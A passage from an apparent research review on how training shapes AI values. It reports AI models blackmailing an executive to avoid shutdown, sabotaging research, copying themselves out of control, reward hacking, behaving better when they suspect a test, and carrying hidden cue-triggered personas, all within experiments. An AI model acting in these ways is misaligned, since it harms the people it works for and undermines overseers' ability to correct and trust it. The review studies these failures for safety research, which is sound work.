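Both approaches depend on whoever does the later training. A customer who fine-tunes a downloaded model may not have the original safety examples or want to use them. The developer then has to make the behaviour durable before releasing the model. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested one way to do this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They mixed texts about music into some models' pretraining, trained all the models on music texts until they stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. The models predicted music texts about equally well before the chemistry training, but afterwards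 those that had seen music texts in pretraining had forgotten less.

A test straight after training may therefore fail to show which of two methods has the more lasting effect. Feng and colleagues used models with at most a billion weights and measured how well they predicted text, not how they behaved. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gives some evidence about values. The chemistry training lowered every model's scores on tests of values, but the models that had learned those values from the start of pretraining still scored higher than the others. Early training did not clearly protect them from becoming more willing to obey harmful requests.

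In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found that harmless later training could erase a model's improved behaviour while leaving its abilities intact, so a developer who checked only the abilities would miss the loss. They used the same kind of training as Li and colleagues, and the improvement survived better in models that had first trained on documents. This is more encouraging than the animal experiment, where the advantage of documents over questions and answers disappeared.

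The improvement also lasted better when the researchers mixed the model's own answers to ordinary questions into the training that produced it, even though those answers were unrelated to the behaviour being taught. When de la Fuente and Conmy added such answers only after that training had finished, the answers restored abilities the model had lost but weakened the behaviour.

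## Do reasons work better than examples alone?

A training example can show an AI doing the right thing, and it can also explain why the action was right. Most of the documents described so far did both, so we can't tell from their effects which part mattered. Kutasov and colleagues compared examples with and without explanations while trying to fix a fault in Anthropic's models.

### Temptations in a fictional office

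Anthropic uses the term *agentic misalignment* for cases where a model, working on its own with tools such as email, does something harmful to protect itself or reach a goal. In one test, the model had the goal of serving American interests. It read in its email that the company was about to shut it down and that Kyle, the employee in charge, was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose Kyle unless he cancelled the shutdown. Two other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Researchers call a staged temptation like this a *honeypot*.

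Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in up to 96% of test runs, according to Kutasov and colleagues. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which introduced the tests in 2025, reports no such behaviour in real use at the time. It also reports that Claude misbehaved less when it said it was being tested.

Kutasov and colleagues blame the misconduct on a gap in Claude's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. When they reran a small version of this training, misconduct fell only slightly and then levelled off. They think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories when it faced unfamiliar situations.

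Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models behind them. These models finished pretraining before Anthropic published the tests, so their pretraining data couldn't have included descriptions of the tests.

### Refusing with and without reasons

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations very like the tests. Claude invented tens of thousands of scenarios, each with a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not act unethically. Training on these transcripts reduced average misconduct across the three tests only from 22% to 15%.

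The researchers then produced new responses by giving the model an extra instruction while it answered, and removed the instruction before training. The best instruction was to oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave the final decision to humans. The model refused in the new transcripts too, but it discussed its values more. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3%.

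| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals of similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The results were similar when the researchers compared sets of exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference. "Reasoning" here means the explanation in the model's visible response, since the researchers had switched off its separate private reasoning.

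The comparison doesn't cleanly separate reasons from examples. Even the ordinary refusals contained some moral reasoning. In one, an AI that inspects fishing boats declines to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. The extra instruction also encouraged openness and deference to humans, and a model could learn those habits without learning why they matter.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

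The last row of the table is the most surprising. It covers conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, asks whether automatic defences should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. An earlier automatic response had cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what caused that failure, and suggests ways to speed up approval without removing it.

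Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of cases resembling the tests. Kutasov and colleagues say in their introduction that the advice cut misconduct to zero, but their detailed figures imply about 1%. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like cases reduced blackmail but did not improve the audit results.

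The same contrast appeared in Anthropic's released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on test-like cases. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only supporting evidence.

Anthropic also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Haiku 4.5 was trained on similar cases and later models' training data may have included descriptions of the test.

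Claude wrote the advice conversations in six steps:

1. It drew up a list of relevant principles from the constitution.
2. For each principle, it invented situations in which a user has a difficult problem with fairly high stakes.
3. It wrote the user's question.
4. It revised the question to sound more like a real person, who seldom sets out the whole background in tidy paragraphs.
5. It answered, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
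6. It reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

Skipping step 4 raised misconduct to 2%, which was within the margin of error, but skipping step 6 raised it to 19%, hardly better than no training. Advice therefore did little good unless the answers were excellent.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that good advice teaches ethical reasoning. That is plausible, but rewriting the advice could change Claude's recommendations as well as the reasons for them. To isolate the effect of the reasons, the researchers would have to keep each recommendation fixed and rewrite only the explanation.

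### Smaller tests of the same idea

de la Fuente and Conmy tried to separate reasons from examples in models with 4 billion weights. They trained one to draw a box around its final answers to maths questions, then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of those answers. When every training response began with a sentence saying that it always boxes its final answer, the figure was 94.5%.

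This is a very thin reason, and it may work simply because a model that has just written that it always boxes its answers is likely to go on and box one. Starting the model's response with that sentence made boxing more likely even without the training.

A sentence unrelated to boxing also had a large effect. When each training response began "This is one question from a larger set of problems", the model boxed 62.5% of its answers on other subjects. Other irrelevant sentences produced rates as low as 21.5%. The researchers have no explanation. The real reason still worked best, but more than half of its advantage over plain examples might come from something other than its meaning.

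Their experiment on animal welfare came closer to providing the missing control. They took advice that explained a concern for animals, kept the recommendations, and replaced the explanations with ordinary practical reasons. On 200 new questions, models trained on the original advice showed more concern for animals than models trained on the altered version. However, the grader scored how much concern each answer expressed, which is what the researchers had removed from the altered advice. A better test would measure whether the models recommended different actions.

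Some improvements needed no added reasons. Kutasov and colleagues varied the background instructions in conversations used for reinforcement learning and added descriptions of tools the model never needed. Misconduct on the honeypots then fell faster. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios led to improvements on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training had not covered. Realistic and varied practice may therefore achieve some of what Anthropic attributes to explanations.

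### Documents about Claude and stories about kind AIs

Stories can also explain a decision, by describing what a character is thinking. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow the constitution, then on ordinary conversations. The model misbehaved significantly less than a copy that had skipped the fiction, although the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. The copy received no other text in place of the fiction, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement depended on the fictional AIs' good behaviour.

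A later set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, portrays characters with what the researchers call good "mental health". They set boundaries, deal calmly with their own mistakes and stay composed in difficult conversations. In many of the stories, the most dramatic event is an awkward exchange with a user. Adding these stories to the documents about the constitution cut blackmail and other misconduct in honeypot tests by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

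Those documents imitate typical pretraining material, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Some criticise the constitution, because the researchers wanted a range of opinions. Training on a collection of more than 300 million tokens, including a few stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A large collection with more emphasis on positive stories reduced it from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling as the researchers added text.

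These figures are for blackmail alone, while the earlier fall from 22% to 1% is an average of three tests on a finished assistant, so comparing them can't show that advice works better than documents. Anthropic uses both, and Kutasov and colleagues think principles and demonstrations work best together. Baines and colleagues provide some support for this, since their documents had less effect when they described rules without showing anyone apply them.

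Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter. They suspect that the psychological skills help, but say that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might work just as well.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) offers some evidence from stories that contain no AIs. In one experiment, a helpful human character gives good advice about spreadsheets and never complains, but the narration describes body language that suggests the character dislikes them. After training on such stories, a model chose spreadsheet tasks less often. A model can therefore pick up a preference from narration even when no character states it, which fits Anthropic's reason for describing its characters' inner lives.

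In another experiment, helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had a different one. The trained assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit more often. If the same is true of good conduct, a story should work better when its hero resembles the assistant in manner. For example, a story about a polite human librarian might teach more than one about an admirable but sarcastic robot.

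### Does the model apply the lesson to itself?

In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", though misconduct was still fairly high under its own name. Kutasov and colleagues infer that safety training had tied some of the good behaviour to the Claude character, and that the model partly stopped acting as that character when the name changed.

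Models trained on the constitution showed a related gap, giving different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" The gap remained when later training included excellent answers based on the constitution, and it was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn what Claude is supposed to believe without fully treating those beliefs as its own.

The researchers found signs that the models had done more than memorise the text. Models that could recall more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. But models trained on more text tended to do better on all three measures, so the correlation doesn't show that knowing the constitution causes good behaviour.

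The improvement also lasted through later reinforcement learning meant to make the model harmless. The researchers put four versions of a small model through this training. One had received only ordinary fine-tuning, while the other three had been trained on the constitution documents and then on different conversations. The versions that behaved better beforehand kept their lead throughout.

This is encouraging, but the later training pushed in the same direction as the documents, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the rewards favoured something else. In the dispatch task, a few conflicting examples had erased most of the documents' effect. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would probably not stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating. They also note that all the work was done at one company, on older and mostly smaller models, and that other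 developers might get different results.

### How reasons change what examples teach

An example usually fits more than one explanation, so a model that has already read an explanation may learn something different from it. This is why Li and colleagues put documents before example conversations, a method they call *model spec midtraining*. (A model spec is a document that sets out how a model should behave, like Anthropic's constitution.)

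Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, describe a demonstration by Li and colleagues in which documents linked certain cheese preferences with pro-American values. When the researchers then trained the model to express one of these traits, it also developed the other. Cheese preferences have no natural connection with pro-American values, so the model must have learned the link from the documents.

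Another of their specs teaches a philosophy of impermanence, which might make a model less inclined to preserve itself. The tests gave the model chances to kill someone or to copy itself out of the company's control. In models trained on this spec, De la Fuente and Conmy found that training on documents helps an improvement survive harmless later training. At the worst point, the model trained only on example conversations had lost 88% of its improvement, compared with 39% for the model trained on the documents before the conversations. They ran this comparison once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

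### How deeply do models hold beliefs from documents?

Training on documents might change only what a model says. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they trained a model with 70 billion weights on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with ordinary web text. They judged the depth of the resulting belief in three ways:

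- whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs;
- whether it stood by the fact when told to question its training, or when another model argued against it;
- whether its internal activity resembled its activity for statements it already treated as true.

Plausible falsehoods did well on all three. When the researchers put the same facts in the prompt, the model used them in tasks but often abandoned them under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept facts stated in a prompt, and these beliefs were also easier to overturn than beliefs learned from documents.

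Even training on documents instilled absurd claims less firmly than plausible ones. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

The variety of the documents mattered too. With the total fixed at 40,000, more varied documents greatly improved the model's use of the fact in related tasks but made little difference when the researchers asked about the fact directly. A developer who only asks a model about its principles could therefore miss the benefit.

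Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught the constitution better than conversations containing the same information, and cite Slocum and colleagues for a similar result. But Slocum and colleagues found that conversations worked just as well when the model trained on both the user's and the assistant's words. The usual practice of training only on the assistant's words may explain some of the difference.

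These experiments concerned facts, and Slocum and colleagues warn that values may behave differently. For example, a model could firmly believe that Claude refuses to blackmail people and still blackmail someone.

Jose and Stastny trained a model to hold a belief that passed most such tests but failed to guide its later learning. They trained it on about 56,000 documents they had written, which presented *reward hacking*, or cheating to earn a reward, as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then defended this view in debate and judged its own cheating more leniently. Next, the researchers rewarded it for cheating on programming problems.

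After learning to cheat, the model trained on the documents became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on them. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, while the five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. This suggests that the model had not fully absorbed the excuse, since learning to cheat should not then have made it behave badly elsewhere. In models that had not been trained on the documents, stating in the prompt during training that cheating was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

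Documents worked better when they taught the model a new link. Jose and Stastny trained another model on documents saying that AIs that cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences. After that model learned to cheat, it reasoned from consequences more often. They suspect that the first set of documents failed because pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character. They tested only one model and one kind of cheating, and more text might have overcome the old link. Still, their results suggest that a reason can change how a model talks about a behaviour without changing what it learns from practising it.

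### Is this like people noticing the point?

These results resemble a finding from the human studies, where exemplars generally reduced bias more when people noticed the racial pattern. In both cases, good examples seem to have more effect when their point is explicit, but this similarity isn't evidence of a shared mechanism.

People in the racial-bias studies could overlook the pattern, but a language model processes every word of a training example. In the advice conversations and boxed answers, the model also practised writing the reason, whereas the participants only had to hear or notice the pattern. The model may then write a similar reason in a new situation and act consistently with it. Noticing the pattern also can't explain why an irrelevant sentence made a model box so many of its answers.

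The link between knowing the point and acting on it needs to be tested separately in models. Anthropic's models that could recall more of the constitution blackmailed less, but some of Baines and colleagues' models quoted the Charter and still didn't follow it.

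## Do trained dispositions depend on context or rebound?

Some of Baines and colleagues' models quoted the Charter and then broke it, and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. In both cases the models had learned something good but applied it only in some settings. A rebound would be more serious, because the model would end up behaving worse than if nobody had tried to improve it.

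### Swapping "he" and "she"

*Counterfactual data augmentation* is the closest thing in AI to an experiment with counter-stereotypical exemplars. Developers copy ordinary sentences with the gender words swapped, so that "the nurse picked up her bag" also appears as "the nurse picked up his bag", and train a model on both versions. They can do the same with words that indicate race.

Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, describe several versions of counterfactual data augmentation, which swaps the gender in training sentences. If a collection has 100 sentences about nurses, 90 about women and 10 about men, training on the originals and their gender-swapped copies together gives 100 of each. Training on the copies alone gives 10 about women and 90 about men, which reverses the pattern. Developers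 can also swap each sentence with a probability of one half, which gives about 50 of each without adding any text.

In the balanced versions, male nurses appear as often as female nurses and in the same situations, so a model has little reason to treat them as exceptions. A quiz about ten admired people can't balance a person's lifetime of experience in this way.

Simple gender swaps can produce unnatural text, such as a sentence about a man's pregnancy, and training on it can make a model less fluent. Parihar and colleagues used a larger model to rewrite the swapped sentences with more natural context, then discarded those that were most ambiguous to the smaller model they wanted to improve. They report less gender bias in five small models, without the usual loss of fluency. Swapping may also leave most of a text unchanged. In *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025), which tried the technique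 on Maltese models, it altered 17.4% of the sentences.

The usual tests measure how often a model prefers a sentence that fits a stereotype to one that contradicts it. A score of 50% counts as unbiased, but a model could also score 50% by favoring the usual stereotype for half of all jobs and the opposite one for the other half.

An older study, Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), shows another problem that a good score can hide. It examined two methods for removing gender bias from *word embeddings*, the fixed lists of numbers that many language systems used to represent words before today's chatbots. Words that people use in similar ways had similar lists. One method erased the component that separates "he" from "she", and the other confined gender to a single number that users could ignore.

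Both methods did well on the standard measure, which checks whether a word such as "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he". Gonen and Goldberg then took the 5,000 words that were originally most strongly gendered and trained a program on 1,000 of them to guess the original gender of the rest. The program was right 89% of the time after the first method and 97% after the second, compared with about 98% and 99% before treatment and 50% by chance. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

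Gonen and Goldberg did not test sentence swapping, which changes a model's training text and not just the finished embeddings. Recovering an association with a program also doesn't prove that a language system uses it. But their result shows that developers can bring a measure of bias close to zero without removing most of the associations behind it.

### Fair statements and hidden associations

Language models can show a similar gap. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) found that models made fairly positive statements about Black people when asked directly. But they were more likely to suggest less prestigious jobs for an author, and to convict the author of a crime, when the author's text was in African American English rather than standard English. Training on human feedback had widened the gap, because it improved the open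 statements without removing the hidden bias.

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of split in GPT-4, which showed no bias on three standard tests but showed bias on an indirect one. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes the indirect test, in which the researchers gave a model two names, such as John and Sara, and asked it to match them with words such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen". Most of the models that passed the explicit tests produced stereotyped matches. When a user then asked ChatGPT whether it could be wrong, it immediately pointed out the bias in its own answer.

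The test is indirect only in that the question doesn't mention bias; unlike the IAT, it doesn't measure response speed. There is no correct way to divide "kitchen" and "professional" between John and Sara, so a model may give the pairing most common in human writing. That doesn't show that the model would treat John and Sara differently. Hofmann and colleagues' study is more informative because the models made recommendations about people.

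*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, in some cases, models show less implicit bias when they reason before answering. This reasoning doesn't change a model's weights, so the biased association is presumably still there, and the model may produce it again when it answers without reasoning.

### Safe in conversation, unsafe at work

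Models trained to write insecure code can become malicious in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this and named it *emergent misalignment*. Their models praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training examples contained only code.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. The effect tended to appear late in training, after the models had learned the coding task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping earlier.

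Researchers can use emergent misalignment to test whether good examples can repair a model that has gone wrong. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used ordinary chats to safety-train models that had learned to cheat during realistic reinforcement learning and had then begun to misbehave more widely. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the misconduct disappeared from tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models carried out tasks. Kutasov and colleagues blamed Claude's blackmail on the same failure of chat-based safety training to carry over fully to tasks.

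Dubiński and colleagues looked for the same pattern under more controlled conditions. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. In two others, they combined insecure code with helpful, harmless conversations, either mixed together or one after the other. They then asked the models questions such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a cue from the harmful examples. The cue was a mention of fishing or the sea for the recipes, and an instruction to format the answer as Python for the code.

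| Training | Harmful answers without the cue | Harmful answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% safe recipes, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 1% to 9% on three questions |
| 80% good conversations, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 good conversations | Close to 0% | 0.4% |

The harmful answers had nothing to do with recipes or code, so the cue brought back a generally malicious character. A developer who didn't know what was wrong with the training data would be unlikely to guess the cue.

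Dubiński and colleagues warn, fairly, that all three treatments can create false confidence, but the third worked much better than the second. A rate of 0.4% is only about ten answers in 2,400. The third probably worked better because a model that sees both kinds of example together can fit them all by behaving well in conversation and badly in code, like the toy network that learned to be honest with email and cheat at coding. When the good conversations come last, the training no longer rewards the bad habit.

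MacDiarmid and colleagues also trained on the good examples last, but much more of the misconduct remained. This may be because their tests were less similar to the safety training. A long programming task differs from an ordinary chat question far more than an oddly formatted chat question does.

### Does a good character make its opposite easier to summon?

None of this misconduct is a rebound, because it was weaker, or at least no stronger, after the good examples than before. The best-known argument that good training could backfire is the *Waluigi effect*, named after Nintendo's spiteful counterpart to the heroic Luigi. Nardo argued in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* in 2023 that after developers train a model to have a good quality, it becomes easier to get the opposite quality out of it.

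Nardo gives three reasons. People tend to write down rules where others break them, so a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that someone there has been discussing them. A detailed description of a character also supplies most of a description of its opposite, since only the direction of each trait has to change. And stories that introduce a hero usually introduce a villain. A model that has learned these patterns from human writing might therefore predict that a very well-behaved assistant will turn out to be a rebel in disguise.

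Nardo also conjectured that such a model would sooner or later switch to the bad character and stay there. A truly polite character is never rude, so one rude reply is enough to show that the character is bad. A polite reply doesn't show that the character is good, because a villain can pretend to be polite.

Commenters found a mistake in this argument. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to be a polite character, who is never rude, or a pretender, who is rude in half of its replies. Each polite reply doubles the odds that it is the polite character. After ten polite replies, the chance that it is the pretender is 1 in 1,025. The chance that it will ever turn rude starts at 50% and falls with every polite reply.

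Other commenters defended Nardo by pointing out that a model can consider only a limited amount of text. If it considered only the last ten replies, the pretender's probability would never fall below 1 in 1,025, and the chatbot would turn rude after about 2,000 replies on average. With a memory of 100 replies, it would practically never turn rude. But a pretender who was rude less often would be harder to rule out, so the argument doesn't refute the hypothesis. Nardo accepted that the switch is not inevitable.

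The evidence in the post is thin. Nardo cites conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile and didn't recover, as well as *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. Neither shows what would have happened without the training. A model without politeness training might be even easier to provoke.

Nardo's better evidence comes from Perez and colleagues, who found that models with more training on human feedback tended to express a stronger wish not to be shut down. This tendency is unwanted, but the training rewarded helpfulness, and a wish to keep running could be a side effect of wanting to help rather than the opposite of it.

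*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a mathematical theory of how the Waluigi effect could arise but does not test it.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, documents saying that Claude never cheats made the model cheat slightly less. It should have cheated more if stating a rule suggests that someone breaks it. Tice and colleagues' good examples also made harmful choices much rarer, and in OpenAI's experiment even documents about badly behaved AIs did no lasting harm. These results count against the idea that describing good behaviour usually produces bad behaviour. They are weaker evidence on the original hypothesis, which is that a determined user would find it easier to bring out the opposite character. To test that, researchers would have to give the same provocations to a model trained on good examples and to a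 copy trained without them.

Emergent misalignment is caused by training on bad examples, whose badness spreads to the model's other behavior. It can look like the Waluigi effect, because a helpful assistant suddenly talks like a film villain. But in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in models that had never had safety training, and so had no trained good character to rebound from. They also found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to make a misaligned model behave well again.

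OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also reports that some patterns of internal activity become weaker in misaligned models. When the researchers strengthened some of these patterns, the models behaved better. This fits poorly with the idea that a strong good character makes its opposite easy to bring out, although strengthening a pattern directly is not the same as training the model.

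The closest result to a real rebound comes from Ji and colleagues' work on elasticity. After later training on bad examples, models that had received more good training ended up worse than models that had received less. But even the models with the least good training had seen 1,000 good examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether any of them ended up worse than a model that had seen none.

### Telling a model not to say a word

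Two recent studies tested whether language models have a version of the white bear problem, in which forbidding something can make it more likely. Both used instructions in a prompt and did not train the models, so they can't show that a trained disposition rebounds.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, gave nine open models prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep." They added up to 1,024 tokens of other text and measured how likely the model was to write the forbidden word next. The word was most likely soon after the instruction, an effect they call a rebound, and text on a related subject strengthened it. One of the larger models, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no rebound.

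Their baseline doesn't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of mentioning it. They compared the word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after a very long stretch of other text, when the instruction had presumably lost most of its influence. But any recent mention of sheep could make "sheep" more likely, so a better control would mention sheep without forbidding the word. Several of the models, including GPT-2 Small, had also never been trained to follow instructions, so their failure to obey one is not surprising.

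Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used an untreated baseline and asked one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to complete 2,500 sentences, such as "The capital of France is", with a single word. The model completed each sentence 16 times under normal instructions and 16 times after being told not to use the obvious answer. The table shows how often it used the forbidden word anyway.

| Probability of the word without the ban | Used the word despite the ban |
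|---|---|
| Below 20% | 5% |
| 20% to 40% | 14% |
| 40% to 60% | 21% |
| 60% to 80% | 22% |
| 80% or more | 44% |

The ban usually made the model less likely to use the word, especially when the model would otherwise almost certainly have used it. But in about 16% of all the sentences, it raised the word's probability above what it would have been with no ban. This happened in 27% of the sentences where the model's top answer broke the rule and 13% of those where it didn't.

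The ban helped least when the model was already unlikely to give the obvious answer. Across the 1,004 sentences where that answer had a probability below 20%, the ban made almost no difference on average. It raised the word's probability by an average of 41 percentage points in the 62 sentences where the model's top answer broke the rule. In the others, it lowered the probability by only 2 points, since the probability had little room to fall.

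Rana found that failures differed from successes only in the last few layers of the model, where the push towards the forbidden word was stronger. The model paid a lot of attention to the forbidden word and little to "do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern doesn't explain the failures.

Even the 16% are not much like a human rebound, because the instruction was still in force. In a rebound, a thought returns after the person stops suppressing it. The 16% more closely resemble the finding that people have trouble suppressing a thought while they are busy with something else.

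Developers need to know whether examples that mention bad behaviour in order to reject it might teach that behaviour. Rana's results suggest that a bare prohibition could occasionally do so. Tice and colleagues' documents, which reduced harmful choices, not only prohibited bad behaviour but also showed what the AI did instead.

### Labelling bad examples as requested

A model can learn different things from the same examples, depending on how the developer presents them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. But when they began every training conversation with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and removed it after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead,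 the model learned to answer in Spanish but didn't write in all capitals.

This technique, *inoculation prompting*, also works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples of insecure code. The model still learned to write insecure code, but when tested without the instruction, it rarely behaved maliciously elsewhere. The instruction had to describe the unwanted behaviour. A similar one that mentioned writing code but didn't mention making errors gave no protection.

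Tan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of surprise. Once a model has been instructed to speak Spanish, a Spanish answer is no longer unexpected, so the model has little left to learn from it. To test this, they first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked almost as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A similar test with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

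Anthropic has begun to use inoculation in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues report that when models learned to cheat in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, inoculation reduced the resulting misbehaviour by 75 to 90%.

The unwanted behaviour may remain in the model and reappear with the right cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the same format as those answers, the model said Hitler 31% of the time. Models inoculated with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never gave that name, but they gave it nearly every time when the researchers put the instruction back.

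Other instructions could have the same effect, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied greatly between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt made the model much harder to trigger. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests why the triggers can look odd. Prompts bring the behaviour back more strongly when the internal activity they produce is similar to that produced by the original instruction, and this similarity predicts their strength better than similarity of wording does.

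The jump from 31% to nearly 100% is the clearest case in this research of a protective measure making a behaviour more common than it would otherwise have been, at least in one setting. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 31% comes from a test without any added instruction, and some instructions also raised the rate in models without inoculation. The model also learned from bad examples and attached what it learned to a cue, so this isn't a rebound from good examples.

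Two changes to the training answers weakened the cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt restored, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on answers without reasoning and 3.1% after training on answers with reasoning. Most of that drop remained when the researchers deleted the reasoning and trained only on the answers it had led to, which gave a rate of 6.3%.

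Inoculation may also weaken the effect of good examples. If a training conversation opens with an instruction to be honest, the model can learn to be honest when instructed but learn little about how to behave otherwise. Kutasov and colleagues used an extra instruction to produce their best examples for Claude, but removed it before training. Researchers could test how much this mattered by training one copy of a model with the instruction left in and another with it removed, then comparing how they behave when nobody asks them to be honest.
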